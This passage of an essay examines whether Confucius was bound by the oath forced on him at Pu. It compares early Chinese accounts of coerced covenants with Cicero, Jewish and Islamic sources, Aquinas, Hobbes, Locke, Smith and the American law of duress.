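Other captives kept their oaths, with terrible results. In 701 BCE Song trapped Zhai Zhong, a minister of Zheng, and threatened to kill him unless he put Song's candidate on Zheng's throne. He swore and did it, and the ruler he had installed a few months earlier fled. The new duke later lost the throne. In 680 he invaded Zheng from exile and captured an officer named Fu Xia, who offered to restore him in exchange for being released. After the two swore a covenant, Fu Xia killed the ruler of Zheng and his two sons and let the duke in. The duke then killed Fu Xia for disloyalty.

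These two cases suggest a better argument for Confucius than any appeal to spirits. If forced covenants bind, anyone who captures a minister can give him a duty to betray his country. Fear might excuse some of what a captive does, but it would be absurd if an oath sworn in fear made treason obligatory.

This argument covers only some forced oaths. A promise to murder one's ruler is void because of what it requires, and it would be void even if sworn freely for money. But other forced promises are harmless, and a promise to stay out of Wei looks fairly harmless. Confucius held no office there and had left the state more than once of his own accord. His defenders can answer that Pu was in revolt against Duke Ling, who had paid Confucius a salary, and that staying away meant withholding help from a lawful ruler. The argument from treason then applies to the oath at Pu, but only if Confucius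 owed the duke that help.

### Rightness in place of spirits

The Jiayu's appeal to rightness agrees with a familiar Confucian teaching. In the Analects, the disciple Youzi says that people can fulfil their words when trustworthiness is close to rightness (5000yan, *When promises align with what is right, words can be fulfilled*). Mencius holds that a great man need not keep his word so long as he does what is right. Youzi's saying can also be read as advice about what to promise in the first place. That reading is awkward for Confucius, who swore to something he evidently thought he should not do.

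Hua Jun and Han Xiaoru (2024), in *《论语》“子见南子”章新诠*, argue that Confucius himself changed what an oath was about. Their evidence is an oath he swore freely when his disciple Zilu was displeased that he had visited Nanzi. Confucius declared that if he had done wrong, Heaven should reject him. The form was conventional at a time when people swore by the Yellow River, the sun or a dead lord, and Hua and Han think it called on these powers to see the truth. They compare three versions of an oath by a prince of Jin, who invokes the river's water in two of them, while in the third the river god is watching.

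In Hua and Han's view, Confucius applied a new standard. An ordinary covenant tested whether people had done what its sponsor wanted, but Confucius asked Heaven to judge whether he had followed the Way, the right course for a human being. They add that by his time many people had broken oaths without suffering for it, so oaths needed a firmer basis than fear of the spirits.

Hua and Han do not discuss Pu, but on their theory the Shiji's answer would belong to the older view of oaths and the Jiayu's to the newer one. The theory rests on slight evidence, a single vague word for wrongdoing in Confucius's oath to Zilu. They take the word's meaning from Zhu Xi, the twelfth-century Confucian commentator, who explained it as acting against ritual and the Way. The moral standard they find in the oath may therefore owe more to Zhu Xi than to Confucius.

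Older commentators defended Confucius's visit to Nanzi with an argument that could also apply to the oath at Pu. Li Chong, quoted in a sixth-century commentary, admitted that Confucius had departed from normal practice and broken ritual by meeting her. But he thought that a sage who did this must have been exercising discretion (quan 權, literally "weighing"), the judgment of when to set a rule aside. Miao Bo, quoted in the same commentary, explained that the people of Wei were suffering under a bad ruler and needed Confucius's help, and that he had to go through Nanzi to give it. One could similarly argue that he had to get past Pu to help them.

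This defence gives up Zisi and Zizhan's claim that a forced covenant never binds. It treats the covenant as a real obligation that gave way to a more important one, so Confucius would have needed a good enough reason to break it. The chance to help the people of Wei might have been one, but Duke Ling had already employed him once without result.

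## The case that Confucius should have kept his word

In the best-known early Chinese story about a forced oath, Duke Huan of Qi kept his word. He ruled from 685 to 643 BCE and became the first hegemon, a lord whom the Zhou king recognised as leader of the other states. In 681 BCE he met Duke Zhuang of Lu at Ke to swear a covenant. Qi was the stronger state and had been taking Lu's land.

### The oath at Ke

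The Gongyang commentary on the Chunqiu, which scholars wrote down in the second century BCE, tells the story mostly in dialogue. Before the meeting, Duke Zhuang of Lu says he would be better off dead. His officer Cao Mo proposes that the duke deal with Qi's ruler while he deals with Qi's minister, and follows the duke onto the platform carrying a sword. Guan Zhong, the chief minister of Qi, asks what Lu wants. Cao Mo complains that Qi has pushed its border almost up to Lu's walls, and asks for the fields of Wenyang, along the Wen River. Guan Zhong tells Duke Huan, Qi's ruler, to agree, and he does. Cao Mo then asks for a covenant as well, and throws the sword away only after Duke Huan has sworn it.

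The commentators concluded that a forced covenant may be broken, yet Duke Huan did not cheat (要盟可犯,而桓公不欺). Cao Mo may be treated as an enemy, they added, yet Duke Huan bore no grudge, and from the covenant at Ke onwards the whole world knew that the duke was trustworthy. Zigong used the same word for "may" on the road from Pu, but here the sentence about Cao Mo helps to settle its meaning. Nobody doubted that the duke had the power to take revenge, so the commentators meant that revenge would have been justified, and presumably that breaking the covenant would have been too.

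The commentators connected this verdict with a detail of the chronicle. The Chunqiu does not give the day of the covenant at Ke, and they explained that Duke Huan's covenants carry no date because people trusted him. Yet his covenant with Lu at Hu, ten years later, does have a date. According to the commentary in the Chinese Text Project's *zhuang gong er shi san nian*, the date marks danger, because Lu was wavering. A master quoted there adds that the fault lay with Lu, not Qi. So on the commentators' own account, Lu, which had extracted a promise at sword point, was later the unreliable partner. A missing date is very poor evidence of anyone's honesty, but the commentators' explanation of it shows how much they wanted Ke to be a turning point.

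In Sima Qian's version, Cao Mo used a dagger instead of a sword. As soon as he put it down, the duke regretted his promise and wanted to keep the land and kill him. Guan Zhong talked the duke out of it, saying that breaking faith would bring him a small satisfaction but lose him the confidence of the other lords and the support of the world. The duke gave back all the land Cao Mo had lost in three battles. The other lords heard about it and were drawn to Qi, and two years later Duke Huan was hegemon. Sima Qian's chapter on Guan Zhong includes the moral that knowing how to give in order to take is the treasure of government.

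Neither Guan Zhong nor the Gongyang commentators said that the duke owed Lu the land, and the commentators' praise makes sense only if he didn't. If the covenant had been binding, keeping it would have been ordinary honesty, and nobody would have traced a great reputation to it. Philosophers call an act like the duke's supererogatory, meaning that it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. On this view, Confucius did nothing forbidden when he went to Wei, but he passed up the chance to do something admirable. That is a much milder criticism than saying he did wrong, though it is still awkward to make of a sage when a warlord had kept a coerced promise.

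Confucius thought well of Duke Huan. In the Analects he calls him upright and not crafty, and credits Guan Zhong with bringing the lords together without using war chariots, but he does not mention Ke.

The argument from reputation is weaker than Guan Zhong made it sound. A ruler who honours promises made at knifepoint gains the trust of his allies, but he also shows that such threats work. Sima Qian himself records an example. In the 220s BCE the crown prince of Yan, a northern state that Qin was about to conquer, planned to have the king of Qin seized and forced to return the land he had taken, "as Cao Mo did with Duke Huan". If the king refused, the assassin Jing Ke was to stab him. Duke Huan had kept his promise at Ke more than four centuries earlier, and his example still encouraged the prince to threaten a king. Jing Ke failed, and said before he died that he had failed because he wanted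 to take the king alive and get a promise out of him.

It is also doubtful that anything of the kind happened at Ke. The Zuozhuan records only that Lu made peace with Qi there, and mentions no weapon or demand for land. In *History and Fiction*, a study of tales about the hegemons, Milburn notes that scholars have long recognised fictional elements in them. Two of the tales she examines are similar to the one about Ke, in that a ruler lets a wrong go and benefits from doing so. Lord Mu of Qin finds that some rustics have eaten his horse, treats them generously and wins their loyalty. King Zhuang of Chu declines to punish a man who has assaulted his queen, and the man later fights bravely for him when Chu is invaded. Storytellers evidently liked this pattern, so the tale's claim that the lords quickly flocked to Qi is weak evidence that keeping forced oaths is beneficial.

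### Good faith without a reward

Blaming Confucius, rather than just admiring Duke Huan more, requires a reason for keeping promises that does not depend on the benefits. Zhao Wu, the leading minister of Jin, came close to giving one in 541 BCE. A colleague warned him that Chu had got the better of Jin at their last covenant and would cheat again. Zhao Wu replied, in the Chinese Text Project's edition of the Zuozhuan, that Chu's bad faith could not harm him. He would make trustworthiness his foundation and carry on, like a farmer who keeps weeding and banking up the soil because good years will come even if there is sometimes famine.

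Zhao Wu expected to benefit eventually from keeping faith, and he was facing a cheat rather than a captor. But he rejected the idea that the other side's misconduct releases you from your word, and the Jiayu version of Confucius's answer comes close to assuming that it does.

Confucius's own teaching counts against him more than Zhao Wu's farmer does. In the Analects, Zigong asks what a government should give up first if it cannot keep its food, its weapons and the people's trust. Confucius would give up the weapons, then the food, because everyone has always had to die, but a people cannot stand without trust. He also tells a disciple to be loyal in dealing with others, even among uncivilised tribes. If loyalty is owed even to them, it is not obvious why Confucius owed less of it to the townspeople of Pu.

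Confucius's defenders can cite another of his answers to Zigong. Asked what makes a man worthy of office, Confucius describes two superior kinds of men and then ranks third those who always keep their word and finish what they start. He calls them stubborn little men, though he allows that they will do. He clearly did not think that a promise settles every question, but the saying only denies that keeping one's word is the highest virtue. It gives no rule for when to break it. By breaking his oath at Pu, Confucius failed to meet even the third-class standard, and he could not claim to have followed a better one without showing what higher purpose he served.

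### Legge's charge of insincerity

James Legge, a Scottish missionary whose translations introduced many English readers to the Confucian books, made the most severe judgement on the oath in the prolegomena to *The Chinese Classics* (1861). The passage is in Liberty Fund's *Confucius*. Legge used the wording of the Shiji: "It was a forced oath. The spirits do not hear such." He noted that the story is also in the Jiayu, but did not discuss the different answer there.

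Legge called insincerity the most serious charge that anyone could bring against Confucius, and he gave three examples. Confucius praised an officer for saying that his horse was slow when he had in fact bravely covered a retreat. He also once pretended to be ill to avoid a visitor. Legge granted that these might be small matters. (The second was hardly a deception, since in the Analects Confucius then picks up his lute and sings so that the visitor can hear him.) Legge considered the broken oath more serious. Confucius had broken it deliberately, "simply on the ground that it had been forced from him", and Legge argued that his example must have harmed the Chinese, because they accepted the story as fact. He connected it with the habit of deceit that foreigners attributed to the Chinese people and their government.

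This last step is the weakest part of his case. He gave no instance of anyone in China who broke an oath and cited Confucius, and he took the foreigners' complaint as established. The timing of his argument was also odd, because British and French forces had made the Qing court sign treaties at Tianjin in 1858 and had occupied Beijing in 1860 to get them ratified. Those treaties were forced covenants too, and a Chinese official could have seen them that way without the story of Pu.

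Legge said he would be glad to find evidence against the story, and was surprised that no Chinese critic had tried to disprove it. He agreed with Jiang Yong, an eighteenth-century scholar, in rejecting the tale that Confucius had a troublesome officer executed in Lu, because it does not appear in the Analects, Mencius or the Zuozhuan. The oath at Pu does not appear in them either, so Legge could have used the same argument against it. One could defend treating the two stories differently, since Legge thought admirers had invented the execution to glorify Confucius, and admirers had less reason to invent a broken oath, but he did not draw this distinction himself.

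He was also wrong about Chinese critics, at least in general. Cui Shu had dismissed most of Sima Qian's biography as slander half a century earlier. Chinese doubters tended to dispute the report without criticizing the act. But if Cui Shu counted the broken oath among the slanders, he agreed with Legge that a good man would not have broken his word, and disagreed only about whether Confucius had.

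Legge condemned Confucius for breaking his word but, strangely, left out the most damaging part of the story, which is what Confucius did once he was free. In Legge's account, Duke Ling receives Confucius with distinction and pays no attention to his lessons, and there is no mention of attacking Pu.

Liu Wu-chi, in *Confucius, His Life and Time* (1955), does report the advice, but makes much less of the affair. In a section bluntly titled "The Sage Breaks His Oath", Zigong "grumbled", Confucius gives his answer about the spirits, and the section ends without comment. The duke's question about Pu opens the next section, under another title, so the reader meets it as court business rather than as the sequel to a promise. In his preface Liu deplores Confucius's attitude to women and serfs and finds him priggish at court, but he does not count the oath among these faults.

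### What he chose, what he gained and what he did with it

A critic can build a stronger case from the events than from Legge's theology. Confucius was not helpless when he swore, because Gongliang Ru had frightened the men of Pu into offering terms. Confucius could have asked for different ones, and he knew how to because he had done it seven years before.

In 500 BCE Confucius was master of ceremonies for Lu when its duke met the duke of Qi to swear an alliance at Jiagu. As Legge tells it, following the Zuozhuan, Qi sent in armed tribesmen to seize the duke of Lu. Confucius told the other side that weapons had no place at such a meeting because they were unlucky before the spirits, contrary to right, and impolite between men. The duke of Qi ordered the tribesmen away. When his officers then read out a clause that obliged Lu to supply 300 chariots for Qi's campaigns, Confucius had a messenger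 add that Lu would do so only if Qi returned the fields by the Wen. Qi returned them. They were apparently the same fields that Cao Mo had demanded at Ke, so Lu must have lost them again. Confucius thus objected at Jiagu before the oath was sworn and got the terms changed, whereas at Pu he accepted the terms and is known to have objected only to Zigong.

Confucius's defenders can also cite Jiagu. His rebuke there appeals to both the spirits and rightness, while his answer about Pu appeals only to the spirits in the Shiji and only to rightness in the Jiayu. If the Zuozhuan reports his words accurately, he already believed years before Pu that force spoils a covenant. He also had the support of a duke and a state at Jiagu, whereas at Pu the alternative to swearing was more fighting, in which his disciples might have died. He did choose to swear, but so did Duke Huan with a sword in front of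 him, and nobody thinks that choice made the duke's promise free.

That is a good reply about swearing the oath, but it does not cover the journey to Wei. Once outside the walls, Confucius could have kept his promise at no risk by taking another road.

Confucius also accepted the benefit of his promise, since the rebels opened the gate because he swore, and he left through it. In ordinary dealings, someone who accepts the goods cannot complain about the price afterwards. If Confucius thought the bargain worthless, he could have said so and stayed where he was.

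The defenders reply that the rebels gave Confucius only what was already his in exchange for the oath. He had been free to use the road before they stopped him, and a thief who returns a purse has not done its owner a favour. Release was a large benefit compared with being locked up but none compared with being left alone, and the second comparison is the correct one if the rebels had no right to stop him.

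This is convincing against highwaymen, but less so against the rebels at Pu, who had good reason to think Confucius served Duke Ling. Most garrisons would have stopped his party. If the rebels were entitled to hold people they suspected of serving the duke, then releasing them on one condition was a concession, and Confucius owed something in return. They had no such right if the revolt itself was wrong. Sima Qian does not explain what they were fighting for, so we cannot tell from the story whether they had that right.

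The advice to attack is the hardest part to defend. The rebels let Confucius go because they believed he would not help their enemy, and he used his release to tell that enemy the rebels could be beaten. Takagi argues that covenants in this period created a kind of artificial brotherhood between the people who swore them. If even a little of that held at Pu, Confucius broke a bond with the rebels as well as a promise about his route. He compares badly with Duke Huan, whom the Gongyang commentators praised both for keeping the covenant and for not taking revenge on the man who had forced it on him.

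The same commentators also gave a test that Confucius seems to fail. They admired Zhai Zhong, the minister of Zheng whom Song forced to replace his ruler, for using discretion well. By giving in, he saved his ruler's life and his state, and gained time in which the ruler might return. But the Gongyang commentary limits discretion to cases of death or ruin. A man may accept harm to himself in using it, but he may not harm others, and a gentleman does not kill others to save himself. Swearing the oath at the gate passes this test easily. Going on to Wei is doubtful, since nobody's life depended on it, and recommending an attack on Pu looks like the kind of harm the commentators ruled out.

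Defenders can reply that Confucius was already safe, so he was not saving himself at anyone's expense. The duke of Wei asked him about a rebellion in the duke's own territory, and an honest adviser had to answer. He named only four or five people as targets, and if the rest of the town was loyal, he was recommending its rescue. He also owed the ringleaders no kindness. When someone in the Analects suggests repaying injury with kindness, Confucius says to repay injury with justice and kindness with kindness.

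The saying is less helpful than it looks, because the word that Legge translates as "justice", zhí 直, literally means "straight", and Confucius was not straight with the men of Pu. The argument that they were rebels is also shaky. Around the same time, Bi Xi, an officer holding a town in Jin against his chief, invited Confucius to join him, and Confucius was inclined to go. When Zilu objected, Confucius answered that a truly white thing can lie in dark dye without turning black. He stayed away in the end, but since he had considered working for one rebel, he could hardly maintain that a promise isn't binding because it was made to rebels.

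The best defence of the advice is therefore Confucius's duty to Duke Ling. But if he owed the duke honest counsel about Pu, he already owed it when he swore to stay out of Wei, so he promised the rebels something he was not free to give.

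## Promises made from fear in Western, Jewish and Islamic thought and in law

Writers outside China also disagreed about whether a promise made from fear is binding. The Roman statesman Cicero took both sides in *De officiis* (On Duties), which he wrote in 44 BCE. In Book I he treats it as obvious that nobody has to keep a promise extracted by intimidation or deceit. A few pages later he insists that a man who has promised something to an enemy under pressure of circumstances must keep his word. In Book III he returns to the subject with the story of a Roman general who kept such a promise and died for it.

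### Regulus and the pirates

The Carthaginians captured Marcus Atilius Regulus in Africa during their first war with Rome (264–241 BCE). They sent him home to arrange an exchange of prisoners, after making him swear to come back if the Senate refused. In Rome he declined to vote, because he did not consider himself a senator while under oath to the enemy. He then argued against the exchange, saying that the Carthaginian prisoners were young and capable officers and he was an old man. The Senate agreed, and Regulus went back to Carthage, where his captors killed him by keeping him awake.

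One argument Cicero lists for Regulus staying in Rome is that he had no need to fear Jupiter. Cicero accepts this, since he thinks all philosophers agree that a god is never angry and never does harm. But he says an oath is binding because of what it is, a promise made with a god as witness, and not because of what might happen to someone who breaks it. Justice and good faith require keeping such a promise. If Confucius meant only that no spirit would punish him for going to Wei, Cicero would have considered his answer true but irrelevant to whether the oath was binding.

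Another argument comes from a tragedy in which King Atreus says he never keeps faith with the faithless. Cicero replies that the line suits a wicked king, but that people who adopt it as a principle may only be looking for a loophole for perjury.

The argument that matters most for Pu is that an oath extracted by force should not have bound Regulus at all. Cicero answers, "As if force could be brought to bear upon a brave man!" This is a poor reply, because if nobody can force a brave man, the rule in Book I protects only cowards, and Cicero did not present it that way. The reply also fails to show that Regulus had to go back, since courage explains only why he was able to.

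Cicero's distinction between enemies and pirates is a better answer. He says that a man who promises pirates a ransom for his life does no wrong if he fails to pay, even if he swore to do so. A pirate is the common enemy of everyone, so no oath should hold between him and his victim. Carthage was a lawful enemy, and Rome had a code of rules for dealing with such enemies, which Regulus had no right to violate by perjury. Cicero does not explain why these rules matter, but two states at war can hardly exchange prisoners or agree on a truce if no promise made under threat of force is binding.

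He weakens this answer by adding that breaking an oath is perjury only if the swearer understood in his own mind that he should perform it. He quotes a line from Euripides in which a man says his tongue has sworn but his mind has not. Any swindler could use that defence, and the Zheng ministers' argument that a covenant without trust has no substance has the same weakness.

Cicero was much stricter with one of Hannibal's prisoners. After the battle of Cannae in 216 BCE, Hannibal sent ten Romans to negotiate a ransom, under oath to return if they failed. One of them left the camp, went back a little later as if he had forgotten something, and then stayed in Rome, claiming that this return had fulfilled his oath. The Senate sent him back to Hannibal in chains. Cicero comments that one must always consider what a promise means, not just its words. By the same principle, he would reject the defense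 that Confucius was free to advise the duke of Wei as he did because his oath covered only his route.

The men of Pu are hard to place in Cicero's scheme. They were not enemies of all mankind, because their quarrel was with one duke, and they kept their side of the bargain. But Cicero also held that a just war needs a formal demand or declaration first, and a clan that has seized a town can't easily claim to be a lawful enemy. He does allow a person to break faith for the sake of his country. He says that if someone leaves money with you and then makes war on your country, you should not give it back. This exception fits a subject of Duke Ling better than it fits Confucius, who came from Lu.

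One of Cicero's examples does not fit the scheme. Marcus Pomponius, a tribune, was prosecuting a former dictator, partly for banishing his own son to the countryside. The son called on Pomponius at dawn, and Pomponius, expecting new evidence against the father, sent everyone else out of the room. The young man drew a sword and threatened to kill him unless he swore to drop the case. Pomponius swore, told the people what had happened, and dropped the case. Cao Mo had used much the same method on Duke Huan at Ke.

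Pomponius owed the young man nothing under the rule in Book I. Cicero nevertheless admires him and treats his conduct as evidence of how seriously Romans once took an oath. One could reconcile the two passages by saying that Pomponius did more than he had to, as the Gongyang commentators said of Duke Huan. Cicero does not say this himself, and he could not have said it of Regulus, since he thought Regulus would have been a perjurer if he had stayed at home.

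### What the swearer owes to God

The rabbis of the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law compiled around 200 CE, allowed people under threat to make false vows. Their ruling, translated with notes in *Mishnayos Nedarim Perek 3 Mishnah 4*, concerns someone whose produce is about to be taken by murderers, robbers or tax collectors. He may vow to them that it is *terumah*, the portion set aside for priests, or that it belongs to the royal house. This is a false statement about his goods rather than a promise to do something. But a vow normally has religious consequences for the person who makes it, and the rabbis held that this one has none.

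The rival schools of Shammai and Hillel agreed that a victim may vow falsely to a robber, but disagreed about how far the permission went. According to dafyomi.co.il's *Vowing to Robbers*, the school of Shammai allowed any vow except an oath, while the school of Hillel allowed oaths too. The school of Shammai also objected to the victim volunteering a vow that the robber had not demanded, but the school of Hillel did not.

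The tax collectors listed beside murderers were those who took as much as they liked, according to the translation at dafyomi.co.il. *Mishnah Nedarim 3:4*, a scholarly note on the passage, also says the rabbis classed them as criminals whose acts were illegitimate. It dates the rule to before the destruction of the Temple in 70 CE, because the Romans exempted *terumah* from tax only while the Temple stood, and this exemption gave the false vow a practical use. If the rabbis permitted the vow because the collectors were lawless, the permission presumably would not cover a vow to an honest official who demanded a fixed and lawful tax. The rabbis would then be closer to the Jiayu's answer, which appeals to rightness, than to the idea that force alone cancels an oath.

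Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, reached almost the opposite conclusion about what such a person owes to God. In the *Summa theologiae* article *Whether an oath has a binding force* (CCEL), he argues that an oath sworn under compulsion creates two obligations. The compulsion cancels the swearer's obligation to the person who forced him, because someone who uses force deserves to have the promise broken. But the swearer is still obliged to God, in whose name he swore, to do what he said, and in conscience he should accept a loss of money or goods rather than violate his oath.

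Aquinas holds that a traveller who swears to bring a robber money should bring it, but may then go to court to get it back. The traveller may also report the robber to the authorities, even if he swore not to, because an oath that shields a robber is contrary to public justice. This procedure is complicated, but it respects the oath and stops the robber from profiting. Popes had released people from forced oaths, and Aquinas argues that they were relaxing a real obligation for a good reason, not ruling that the oaths had never been binding.

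Aquinas would therefore have said that Confucius owed the men of Pu nothing but still had to answer to God for the oath. Confucius did not mention any obligation to the men, and he denied that the oath bound him before the spirits.

Another part of the article is more helpful to Confucius. Aquinas says that an oath is unlawful from the outset if it stands in the way of a greater good, and one of his examples is a man who swears not to accept high office in the Church when his accepting it would be useful. The man sinned by swearing, and although he does not sin if he keeps the oath, he does much better if he breaks it. An oath to stay away from a state where one might advise the ruler is rather similar. This argument, which does not depend on the rebels' use of force, would let Confucius go to Wei, but only if he could do some good there, and he would have to admit that he should not have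 sworn.

### The bargain with a thief

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), made the boldest case that a promise made from fear is binding. His argument starts from a condition in which no government exists to keep the peace, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. In that condition everyone has a right to everything, so a captor may kill his captive.
2. People give up their rights by a voluntary act, and always for the sake of some good to themselves.
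3. A captive who promises a ransom receives his life, and the captor is to receive money. The promise is therefore one half of an exchange.
4. No law forbids the captive to pay, and whatever a person may lawfully do anyway, he may lawfully promise to do out of fear.
5. What he has lawfully promised, he cannot lawfully refuse to do.

Hobbes concludes that prisoners of war must pay their ransoms, and that a weaker prince must keep a bad peace made with a stronger one out of fear. Even under a government, he argues, if I promise a thief money to save myself, I owe it "till the civil law discharge me".

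Hobbes also tries to answer the obvious excuses for breaking such a promise. He admits that where there is no government, an agreement that neither side has yet carried out lapses as soon as one has reason to suspect the other. But this does not release the captive, because the captor has already done his part by sparing him. Hobbes argues that fear releases someone from a covenant only if it has a new cause, because a fear that did not stop him from promising cannot excuse him from performing. He gives a similar reply to people who thought they need not keep faith with heretics or habitual promise-breakers, saying that a fault bad enough to end an agreement should have been bad enough to prevent it.

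That reply works against someone who could have safely refused to promise. A captive may see his captors' faults and promise anyway because the alternative is death. Hobbes sees no difference between the two cases because he thinks the captive's promise is just as voluntary.

A more serious weakness is that the third step depends on the first. A captor who has a right to kill you gives you something when he lets you live. A thief in an ordinary town has no such right, so he only leaves you with what was already yours, as Confucius's defenders say of the men of Pu. Hobbes then has to rely on the fourth step, which shows only that the victim is allowed to pay, not that he owes the money. His argument is therefore much better for a prisoner of war than for a thief's victim.

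Hobbes does hold that some promises are void. Nobody can give up the right to resist people who come to kill, wound or imprison him, so a promise not to resist never binds. Nor does a promise to accuse oneself without assurance of pardon, or to accuse a father, a wife or a benefactor. An earlier covenant also voids a later one that conflicts with it, because a man who has given his right to one person can't then give it to another.

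Most of these limits would not help Confucius, since an oath to stay out of Wei did not expose him to death or require him to denounce anyone. He could appeal to the last one if he had already promised his service to Duke Ling, but Sima Qian reports only a salary some years earlier, not such a promise. Hobbes would also have dismissed the answer about the spirits. He quotes an old pagan oath similar to the covenants of early China, "Let Jupiter kill me else, as I kill this beast", and holds that such a curse makes people more afraid to break their word but adds nothing to the obligation. On this view, if the covenant at Pu was valid, it bound Confucius whether or not the spirits were listening.

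John Locke rejected Hobbes's conclusion in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He compared a conqueror in an unjust war to a robber who breaks into a house and forces the owner at dagger point to sign away his estate. Locke thought neither gains any title this way. He argued that promises extorted by force and without right do not bind at all. Someone who takes a horse by force must return it at once, or the owner may take it back. Likewise, someone who extorts a promise must release the victim from it, or the victim may release himself.

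This supplies the principle that the Jiayu's answer needs, that nobody gains a right by doing wrong. Locke's words "without right" also allow for a court that makes a loser swear to obey its verdict. But the comparison with the horse is not quite right, because the horse was mine before the theft, whereas the promise did not exist until the robber forced it from me. Locke seems to hold both that the promise never bound me, in which case the robber has nothing to give back, and that I have to release myself from it, in which case it apparently did bind me until I did so.

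Adam Smith took a middle position in the last part of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), where he discusses a traveller who promises a highwayman money to save his life. Smith had no doubt that the highwayman could not justly enforce the promise, but he thought most people feel it deserves some respect, and that no general rule can fix how much. They would think a little worse of a gentleman who promised a small sum and did not pay it, but would think him absurd if he ruined himself to pay a huge one. In Smith's opinion, even someone with excellent reasons for breaking such a promise loses some honour by it.

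Confucius does poorly by Smith's test, because he could have kept his promise by going somewhere else. But Smith reports a feeling and does not fully explain why a promise should deserve any respect when the person who received it has no right to demand that it be kept. Recent philosophers have tried to explain this.

### Hudhayfa on the road to Badr

The closest parallel to Pu comes from early Islamic history. In 624 CE Muhammad, then in Medina, fought the Quraysh, the leading tribe of Mecca, at Badr. Hudhayfa ibn al-Yaman, one of his companions, later explained why he was not there. His account is a hadith, a report of something Muhammad said or did. It appears under the heading "Upholding Covenants" in *Sahih Muslim* (no. 1787), one of the most respected Sunni collections.

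Hudhayfa had set out with his father, Husayl, when men of the Quraysh caught them and accused them of wanting to join Muhammad. They answered that they only wanted to go to Medina. The Quraysh made them give a covenant in God's name to go there and not fight on Muhammad's side. The two men went to Muhammad and told him what had happened. He sent them away, saying that the Muslims would keep the covenant with the Quraysh and ask God for help against them.

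The translator adds in brackets that father and son had set out to join the battle. If so, they lied to their captors before they swore, but neither Hudhayfa nor Muhammad comments on the lie.

The eleventh-century collector al-Hakim has a harsher version, *Mustadrak Al Hakim 5621*. In it, the captors mean to kill the two men, and release them only after they swear not to help anyone against the Quraysh. The two men also tell Muhammad that they are willing to fight if he wishes. In the Arabic text, he answers in the same words as in the other version.

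| | Confucius at Pu | Hudhayfa before Badr |
|---|---|---|
| Captors | Rebels against the duke of Wei | The Quraysh, at war with Muhammad |
| Threat | Detention, after a fight that had frightened the captors | Capture; in al-Hakim's version, death |
| Promise | Not to go to Wei | To go to Medina and not fight beside Muhammad |
| Witness to the oath | Spirits | God |
| Who decided whether to keep it | Confucius | Muhammad, who would have gained two fighters by breaking it |
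| Stated reason | The spirits do not listen, or the forcing was not right | "We" will keep the covenant and ask God for help |
| What followed | Confucius went to Wei and advised an attack on Pu | The two men missed the battle |

In both stories, armed men stop travellers they suspect of going to help an enemy, and release them in exchange for an oath not to. If anything, Hudhayfa had the better excuse, because his captors were ready to kill him, at least in al-Hakim's version.

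A more important difference is who judged each promise. Confucius judged his own oath and ruled in his own favour. Hudhayfa took the question to Muhammad, who would lose his service in war if the promise stood, and Muhammad accepted the loss. Asking Muhammad also removed a difficulty that Confucius's defenders face over Pu. If Hudhayfa owed Muhammad his service in war, he had no right to promise it away, but Muhammad could release him from that duty. Confucius could have told Duke Ling about the oath and asked to be excused from discussing Pu, but in Sima Qian's account he explains himself only to Zigong.

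God's role here is almost the reverse of the spirits' role in the Shiji. Muhammad kept the covenant with his enemies while expecting God to help the Muslims against them. A believer would therefore be wrong to conclude that he may break such an oath because God, its guarantor, is on his side.

Muslim jurists disagreed about whether Hudhayfa had to keep his word. In his commentary on *Hadith 1787*, Abdul Aziz Alvi writes that Muslims should honour agreements with unbelievers to avoid giving them grounds to accuse Muslims of breaking promises, the kind of charge that Legge drew from the story of Pu. But Alvi does not think that keeping this covenant was obligatory, because fighting alongside the leader of the Muslims is a religious duty. He reports that Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i, founders of two of the main Sunni schools of law, allowed a Muslim prisoner to escape if he got the chance, even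 if he had promised not to. Malik, the founder of another, took the hadith to mean that a prisoner must keep his promise. Alvi adds that an oath is invalid if the captors force the prisoner to swear it.

That exception is awkward because it seems to cover Hudhayfa. In al-Hakim's version, he and his father swore to save their lives. If their oath was invalid, Muhammad told them to keep a promise that did not bind them. A modern biography, *Muhammad*, accepts this. In its account, the Quraysh extracted the promise as Hudhayfa was leaving Mecca, and Muhammad's answer was unusually strict, since a coerced promise would not be legally binding. On this view, Hudhayfa, like Duke Huan, kept a promise he was free to break. The biography also reports that Umar, a later leader of the Muslims, threatened to execute any Muslim who cheated an enemy or broke his word to one. Such a severe penalty would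 be strange if keeping promises to enemies were admirable but not required, so Umar must at least have thought that ordinary pledges to them were binding.

### Void and voidable promises

Lawyers avoid some of these difficulties by asking who may cancel a promise, and not only whether it binds. A void promise never binds anyone, while a voidable promise binds unless the coerced party chooses to cancel it. The distinction also affects outsiders. Suppose a man is pressured into signing away his house, and the new owner sells it to a buyer who doesn't know about the pressure. If the original transfer was void, the buyer usually gets nothing, but if it was only voidable, a buyer who paid for the house can usually keep it.

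The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, applies the distinction to duress in sections 174 to 176. If someone seizes my hand and forces it to sign a document, I have not agreed to anything, and there is no contract. If he threatens me and I sign, I have agreed, but I may cancel the contract if his threat was improper and left me no reasonable alternative. Improper threats include threats to commit a crime, to bring a criminal prosecution, or to start a lawsuit in bad faith. A threat to sue in good faith is normally acceptable, however frightening.

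Under American law, therefore, fear alone does not cancel a promise. It also matters whether the pressure was wrongful, as it does for Locke and in the Jiayu. Roman law may have been similar. Cicero says that the praetor, a magistrate with power to grant relief, annulled most promises made under intimidation or deceit, and that statutes dealt with only some of them. This suggests that many such promises had some legal force until the praetor annulled them.

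The early Chinese writers' answers divide along similar lines, though they did not use these terms. The ministers of Zheng called a forced covenant void when they said that it has no substance. The Gongyang commentators wrote that a forced covenant "may be broken", which fits a voidable one much better. Duke Huan had the right to cancel his covenant with Lu and chose not to. Confucius's reply in the Shiji, "It was a forced covenant", sounds more like a claim that the covenant was void.

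Under the modern American rule, the oath at Pu would be voidable at most, because nobody physically forced Confucius to say the words. To have it set aside, he would have to show that the rebels had no right to hold him and that he had no reasonable alternative to swearing. The risk to his disciples might be enough to meet the second requirement.

If he succeeded, he could cancel the promise, but only openly and without much delay. A person who keeps acting as though a contract stands after the threat has ended can lose the right to cancel it. Confucius did not delay, but he apparently never told the men of Pu that he considered the agreement over, and he turned toward Wei while they still believed he would keep it. He had an obvious reason to stay silent while they could catch him, but less reason once he reached the duke.

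### A peace imposed on the loser

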